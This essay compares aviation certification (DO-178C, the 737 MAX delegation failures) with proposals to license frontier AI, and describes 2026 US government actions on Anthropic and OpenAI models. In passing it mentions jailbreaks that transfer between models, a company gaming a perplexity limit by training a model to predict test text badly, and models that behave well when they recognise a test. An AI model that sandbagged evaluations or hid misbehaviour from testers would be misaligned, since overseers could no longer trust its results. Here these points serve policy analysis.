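Industry and regulators have agreed on standards for producing this evidence. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers whole systems. Engineers start with what the airplane has to do and work down to requirements for each system and part. DO-178C, from the American nonprofit RTCA, covers software. It has 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For the most critical software, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back to a requirement.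 A manufacturer may propose another method, but one that follows the standards knows beforehand what the FAA will accept.

A manufacturer can still get the analysis wrong. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In February 2013 the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said it had happened twice in fewer than 100,000 hours. The board later recommended that the FAA train its engineers to make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules on airliner systems, lists that recommendation among those it addresses.

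### Why a trained model lacks design evidence

Engineers can explain how each part of ordinary aircraft software meets a requirement and how that requirement serves the whole airplane. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that they cannot do this with machine learning, because nobody can identify which weights carry out a particular requirement or show that the others do nothing unwanted. The agency concluded that its software guidance is "not adequate" for learned systems. Engineers also normally list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences, but they may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behavior. The FAA's example was a network with thousands of weights, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more.

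Redundancy is also harder to achieve. A developer can have one model check another's answers, but models trained on similar text by similar methods may share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated strings of text that defeated the safeguards of openly available models, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots they had not used to create them. Under the FAA's definition, the failures of two models would count as a single failure if the same input might cause both.

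The FAA examines pilots, who can't supply design evidence either, and an AI agency might try to examine models the same way. The FAA rejects this approach for AI in aircraft and wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm, not as a person, partly because it assigns responsibility to the designer and partly because software malfunctions differently from people. An examiner who has watched a student land well in several crosswinds can reasonably expect the next landing to go well, but GPT-4 often answered requests in Zulu that it refused in English.

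AI models are at least cheaper to test than aircraft. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day, and an agency wants it to average less than one dangerous answer a day. By the formula above, the developer would need three billion test requests without a dangerous answer. At one cent each, the tests would cost $30 million, which a leading developer could afford.

But the formula works only if the tests are a random sample of what people will ask. Someone who wants a pathogen will try one phrasing after another until something works, and three billion ordinary requests might not include any like theirs. Aviation's calculations avoid this problem by leaving out sabotage. If an automated grader judges the answers and misses half of the dangerous ones, the developer needs six billion tests, and the grader may miss the kind of answer that matters most.

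### How far aviation has got with machine learning

The FAA expects its existing rules to cover an AI system that stays fixed after training, because they specify what equipment must achieve, not how to build it. But the agency still has no accepted way to show that such a system complies. It plans to gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence in documents called issue papers. If the manufacturer retrains the system, the new version needs its own safety review. The FAA regards systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic.

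Manufacturers can also use run-time assurance, in which a simpler, conventional program monitors the learned system and takes over if it goes outside safe limits. The certifier can then rely mainly on the simpler program. This is practical in an airplane, where engineers can define and measure limits on altitude or bank angle. A program monitoring a chatbot would have to recognize dangerous chemistry or deception, so it is often another trained model with the same lack of design evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Transportation Department's library, assessed run-time assurance along with other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

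The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more general guidance than the FAA. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels, from systems that only process information to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Its March 2024 guidance covers the two middle levels, in which AI assists people or acts under their oversight. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new version and took comments until August 12. It had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to separate fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving toward requirements for those fields in September.

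EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain" and suggests that regulators ask what the system should not be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to declare a domain narrow enough to test.

Aviation's consensus standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers could not rely on existing standards for AI. In August 2025 the committee released a draft machine learning standard for comment, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE had been aiming to publish it by the end of 2025, but SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a later target of June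 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

The committee has spent about seven years on AI systems that mostly do narrow jobs, such as recognizing a runway in a camera image. Frontier developers already rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but according to EUROCAE, the committee doesn't plan to publish its analysis of the standard's gaps for that kind of training until mid-2027.

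### What exists for frontier models

The federal government tests frontier models, but mostly by agreement with their developers. CSIS reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Officials can learn from these evaluations what a model can do, but no law or standard specifies what result would make it unfit for release.

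President Trump's executive order of June 2026 comes closer to creating a federal standard, though only for hacking. It has national security agencies build a classified benchmark and identify the models that exceed a threshold. Developers who take part then make those models available to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends an outside check by federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train models to get the desired score, but keeping them secret would make it hard for a company that disagreed with a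 result to show that the test was wrong.

Standards for the other dangers are less advanced. In the critique of OpenAI's June plan, Khan found no agreed methods for measuring chemical, biological or hacking capabilities. The gap was widest for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies, using data the companies supply. Khan warned that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, and recommended published methods, independent checks and a final version written by the government.

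Evaluators also lack a recognized qualification. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and fund the system with industry fees. Khan questions whether the country needs a private market. The government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Accreditation also depends on standards, because an accreditor cannot confirm that a laboratory performs a test properly until experts agree on the test.

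Illinois legislators have not waited for agreement on technical standards. According to CSIS, the state's SB 315 requires evaluation by an outside party, while lawmakers in California and New York removed similar requirements before their bills became law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would leave each licensed inspector to propose its own methods.

The European Union wrote its AI Act before the technical standards for it existed. The Act sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical details by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Frontier models fall under separate rules, and the voluntary code of practice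 that accompanies them lets developers set many of their own risk thresholds.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring frontier models by their perplexity, or how well they predict text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

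A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports how well its base models predicted the company's own code. METR, an independent evaluator, calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Eight days after OpenAI's publication, perplexity became the suggested measure for Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) attributes the idea to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

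Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, the measure most laws use, because a better training method lowers a model's perplexity even if compute stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep increasing its models' abilities. A company near the limit would want a worse score, so it might game the measure by, for example, training a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other skills.

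Choosing the test text is also difficult, because models have probably seen most public text during training, which makes their predictions look better than they are, and OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its private code. An independent laboratory could keep a secret collection and run the test itself, but perplexity would still measure ability, not danger. A model has about the same perplexity whether or not a separate filter blocks questions about pathogens. An agency could use perplexity to decide which models to inspect, but not whether to certify them.

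### Standards first, or a regulator first

People who want standards to come before certification worry about arbitrary decisions. Without a standard, a developer could not know what would pass, and a court reviewing a refusal would have little to compare it with. Passing a law also does not guarantee that definitions will follow. In 2022, Congress required companies to report major cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count. Similarly, the EU set a deadline, which led to a proposal to move it.

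The opposing argument is that experts agree on standards when a product cannot be approved without them. Developers have the models and much of the test data, but they have little reason to accept a demanding common test while they can sell their models without one. EASA's proposed specifications support this view, because the agency wrote them in response to a law.

Early aviation also supports it, up to a point. The Commerce Department gained the power to certify aircraft in May 1926 and issued its first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster biplane, ten months later. The FAA did not adopt numerical targets for system failures until 55 years after that. In between, regulators learned from accidents. In March 1931 a Fokker F-10 airliner, a design the department had certified, lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard. In May the department barred many F-10s from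 carrying passengers until it could inspect their wooden wings.

Aviation regulators in 1926 could build on the strength requirements that the Army and Navy already had for the airplanes they bought. Engineers could also pile sandbags on a wing until it broke and compare that load with the loads in flight. The closest AI equivalent is a hacking test, in which evaluators see whether a model can break into a practice network. Nobody has a comparable test for loss of control, since a model might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Aviation regulators could also learn from accidents of limited scale, such as a 1931 crash that killed eight people.

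The FAA certifies new technology before updating its general standards. It traces its 2024 revision of those standards to working groups that began in the 1990s, and some of the criteria it updated dated from 1970. In the meantime, the agency handled new kinds of flight controls by writing special conditions for individual designs. An AI agency could write similar conditions for each frontier model, starting with hacking tests and the security of the weights, and covering other dangers as researchers learned to measure them.

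Special conditions can miss hazards, as the 787's batteries showed, and for AI they would leave out some of the worst dangers at first. The public might take a federal certificate to mean that a model was safe in every respect, so the certificate would need to list the dangers the agency had tested for. Congress would also have to decide whether to allow the sale of models that nobody can yet test for loss of control. If it refused, the agency could not certify any frontier model today.

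## What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about certification by delegation

A product can meet detailed standards and still be unsafe. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, and two of the airplanes crashed within about two years. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 aboard. The usual death toll of 346 excludes an Indonesian diver who died while recovering bodies.

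Several official inquiries followed. Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation, and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which is milder in tone. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The committee's senior Republicans had already drawn the same conclusion from an earlier timeline, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The Democratic staff thought this made matters worse, because it meant that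 an airplane could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months.

### An amendment to a 1967 design

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing therefore needed only an amended type certificate. The FAA's Changed Product Rule normally applies current standards to the parts that a change affects, but it allows older standards if the current ones would add little safety or be impractical. The MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012.

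Boeing persuaded the FAA that it would be impractical and expensive to install a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots sort out several warnings at once. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. House staff thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of both planes that crashed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had applied the rule correctly, and that the rule worked for individual changes. But the rule did not require anyone to examine how the changes would interact across the whole airplane.

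Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, because airlines would save money if their pilots could switch without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million or more.

### One sensor and a late change

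The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

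In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and no rule required it to. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

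Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. Boeing did not redo its safety analysis. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E.

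Boeing's engineers left the analysis alone because they considered high speed the critical case, and thought repeated activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct each of them. They had also concentrated on what looked like the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, and Boeing judged that combination extremely improbable. It never fully analyzed a false reading from one sensor alone, which is what set off MCAS on both flights.

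The severity rating mattered too. Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so the limit was one failure in 10 million flight hours. It multiplied the chance of a failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight range:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

By this arithmetic, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours could pass. The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance. A "catastrophic" rating would also have triggered the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor.

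Hours after its managers approved the 2016 change to MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests did know, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reported. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing had failed to submit certification documents that described the modifications.

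### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work to people outside government for more than 50 years, and most other aviation regulators do too. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer to make findings on its behalf. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorizes a company, and a unit of the company's employees does the work. The agency was supposed to handle novel and safety-critical matters itself, but in 2011 the inspector general warned that the program had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted for it.

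The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification as the project went on. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to figures House staff took from a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share of certification plans at about 40%, perhaps because it counted differently or at another date. It also found that the share grew, and that MCAS safety documents were among the items the FAA first kept and later delegated.

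Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five airliner families. Even if those engineers had done no certification work of their own, each would have had to oversee more than 60 Boeing employees.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure". Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle problems inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the agency to clarify an agreed method of showing compliance, but had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

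Some of Boeing's experts, who reported to the company, noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about faulty readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing colleagues discounted those concerns, and the FAA never heard them.

Having more delegates willing to speak up would not have solved every problem. House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

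### Between the two crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond if the stabilizer moved on its own, but the directive did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 the agency estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

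The estimate implied only about a 2% chance of another crash before the fix. It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 airplanes, which would log 144,000 airplane-years of service in three decades, so the predicted rate was one crash in about 9,600 airplane-years. The 400 or so airplanes flying for the seven months before the fix would log roughly 230 airplane-years.

This calculation depended on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. But by then MCAS had misfired on two Lion Air flights. On the first, the crew recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The second, a day later, crashed. If half of all crews would fail, instead of one in 100, the danger was 50 times greater and the FAA should have expected about one crash before July.

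Boeing delivered nearly 150 more airplanes between the two accidents. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019. The inspector general later found that the FAA's response to the accidents followed its risk assessment process, though some areas needed improvement, according to HSToday.

### The 2020 law, the door plug and delegation now

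The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and the FAA required simulator training. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification.

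In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which corrects several failures in the MAX's certification. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command and explain how it might fail. The FAA must approve each member of a company's delegated unit, and it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work face civil penalties.

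Congress kept delegation and still allows old certificates to be amended. It required modern crew alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022, but then exempted the last two MAX models on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The FAA certified one of those models, the 737-10, in 2026 as a further amendment of the 1967 design. According to the inspector general's page for its 2021 audit, the recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule is still open.

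On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA's weak oversight had contributed. The failure was in manufacturing, so a better design review would not have prevented it. The FAA grounded the affected airplanes within a day and limited MAX production. According to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, a later inspector general audit found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production.

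Boeing still acts for the FAA in 2026, under an authorization the agency renewed for three years in 2025. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX airplanes in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for both, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

### The argument against an FAA for AI

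Josh Hawley and Gary Marcus both warned the Senate in 2023 that AI companies might capture an agency set up to regulate them. The history of the MAX shows how this can happen without corruption. The people who best understand a new technology usually work for the company building it. An agency with too few experts has to let them decide what it sees and whether the product is safe, even though they have careers and deadlines at the company. The agency cannot judge the product itself, so its certificate gives the company's opinion the authority of the government.

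The evidence from the MAX supports most of this argument, but it is less clear that the FAA was unable to judge MCAS. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the international panel thought the agency lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. In its own wording, the panel put more emphasis on the FAA's limited involvement and the scattered information it received. An aviation engineer can easily see the danger of relying on one sensor, and the reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

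An AI agency could be in a worse position than the FAA was. Boeing's engineers could have worked out what a false sensor reading would do, but an AI agency might be unable to judge a model even with every document its developer has.

Defenders of certification can reply that without a regulator, the company judges itself. Boeing largely did so with MCAS, and the crashes that followed were a reason for the FAA to do more of the assessment itself. AI developers already decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. However, a certificate can make other people less careful. Airlines and foreign regulators relied partly on the FAA's approval of the MAX, so an agency that approves AI models without examining them could do more harm than one that openly has no role in approving them.

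Another reply is that flying stayed very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and did not consider delegation unsafe in itself if the regulator was sufficiently engaged. That record is good evidence for delegation in general but weaker evidence for the system the FAA adopted in 2005, because many of the airliners flying in the 2010s had older designs. House staff counted both the MAX and the 787 as products of the newer system, and the FAA had to ground both. But two models are a small sample, and the staff did not examine manufacturers other than Boeing.

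The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX, but the agency and Congress acted on the main lessons only after a second crash. An AI agency could have a model withdrawn much faster than airlines can ground a fleet, at least when the model runs only on the developer's servers.

### Where AI proposals repeat the weakness

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework would both rely on outside evaluators whom the developer normally chooses and pays. This is better than Boeing's arrangement in one respect, because the evaluators would not be the developer's employees. The act also has independence rules for licensed inspectors. But evaluators could still lose a client by writing a harsh report, unless the government assigned evaluators to developers, as Anthropic has suggested.

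Under both plans, evaluators would also report their concerns to the public or the government. Boeing's delegates had no comparable duty to report their doubts about MCAS.

S. 2938, the Senate testing bill, avoids delegation by using federal testers, who could demand material from developers. But the FAA could not have requested a simulator result it did not know existed. So a duty to report unfavorable tests without being asked, like the disclosure duty in the 2020 aviation law, would be more useful than a right to request them.

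Government expertise is scarce in AI too. If CAISI developed its tests with the companies, as OpenAI proposes, it would need enough specialists to notice when a company suggested an easy test, and it would have to keep hiring them. In 2021, after the MAX returned to service, the inspector general found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*.

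An AI agency would have one practical advantage over the FAA, because an evaluator with access to a model can test it thousands of times in a day without relying on the developer's account of it. To understand MCAS, FAA engineers would have had to piece together its description from several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for an older 737. Tests can miss things, but they make it harder for a company to hide a hazard by describing it as an old feature.

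Updates may be the hardest weakness to correct, because developers change their models often. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that must ask a person before it spends money, then removes that requirement in an update and relies on the original tests. The weights could be identical, but the agent could do much more damage, as MCAS could after Boeing changed it in 2016. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would be the first to judge whether an update was material enough to need a new system card. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer less discretion, because it includes examples of substantial modifications. An agency could go further and list changes that always require new tests, including any increase in what a model may do without human approval.

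The proposals include little about testing the people who are supposed to supervise AI. Boeing treated pilots as the backup for MCAS and assumed they would react in time. A developer might similarly count on an employee to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files, even though the employee may be watching 20 agents at once. The agency could put ordinary employees in that situation, without telling them which agent will fail, and measure how long they take to stop it.

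## Who would control the power to block a model

Many people who distrust AI licensing fear that a president could use the agency to punish one developer and favor another. This is the opposite of the problem raised by the inquiries into the 737 MAX, which faulted the FAA for deferring to Boeing. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and got OpenAI to hold back a new one, without a licensing law. Opponents of an AI agency cite those events as a warning, while others cite them as the reason to pass a statute.

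### The order that disclaimed licensing

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order that set up the classified hacking benchmark and voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a framework for the reviews. Under that framework, developers and officials would together choose the "trusted partners" given early access to a model.

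The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. Another clause says that the order gives nobody any right to enforce in court. If an agency used another law to impose a licensing requirement, a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

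### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department used such a route ten days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

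The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. But press accounts described a bypass that let users discover unknown flaws and write working attacks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the department acted through a private letter.

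Commerce often uses such "is-informed" letters to require chip companies to get a license before dealing with particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

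Both grounds were open to challenge. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The restrictions ended through negotiation. On June 26 a second letter lifted them on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances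 changed. The commitments cover models Anthropic had not yet built, so the company still had an obligation that no statute defines.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got the preview on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The White House then cleared a general release for July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), which cites Axios.

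It is harder to establish whether the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two were still fighting over it in court. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. But officials restrained OpenAI within two weeks, and a source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. They gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, possibly because OpenAI had not yet released its model. The evidence is about as consistent with a panicked response to a real danger as with a grudge. A published standard would have made it easier to tell which it was.

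### A rulebook for the companies in the room

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. The executive order made the benchmark classified, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies.

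The known details of the framework come from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either condition. Developers would submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies would review them. During the review, even the developer's staff would have limited access to the model.

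Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has "approved". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported another worry, that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the document. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

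Secrecy of this kind can favor large companies even if no official intends it, because those companies know what the reviewers want and can design for it. Officials can also favor companies more directly, because the executive order lets them help choose the trusted partners who get a powerful model early. A security firm or bank that gets one a month before its rivals has a valuable advantage. Denying a competitor early access would also attract much less attention than blocking a model.

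### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration had taken over the three decisions a licensing agency makes: what standard a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. It said the administration's steps together created a license, though no single step did. Adam Thierer, who usually opposes regulation that the center supports, used nearly the same phrase, "de facto licensing regime". The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

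The administration kept calling its process voluntary. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied acting because of a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that Commerce had evaluated the risk itself, and that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that an ordinary license application gets and did not have to.

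If the authority never responds, a company may proceed under the June 2 order but not under the June 12 directive. That made the directive a true license requirement, though only for two models and foreign users. The GPT-5.6 case falls between them because OpenAI was legally free to ignore the White House but had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A threat that officials never have to carry out is hard to challenge because the company has no order to take to a judge.

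### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An obvious remedy would be to make the agency independent of the president, but the FAA offers little precedent for that. It is part of the Department of Transportation. The president nominates its administrator, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a five-year term, long enough to outlast a change of president. But the law does not restrict the president's reasons for firing an administrator. Michael Whitaker took office in October 2023 and left on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, less than two years into his term. Elon Musk had demanded his resignation four months earlier, after the FAA proposed to fine SpaceX. Officials often leave when the presidency changes hands, so the timing does not prove that Musk drove him out.

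Congress gave more protection to some other bodies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and for decades that decision supported the independence of similar commissions. In 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Alvin Brown from the NTSB. The Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case in June 2026. Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

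If Gadinis is right, the president could fire any member of Cass Sunstein's proposed commission after an unwelcome vote, even if it had five members from two parties. The ruling also weakens part of the aviation model. The NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA orders, is still separate from the FAA, but the president could fire NTSB members as well as the head of the FAA.

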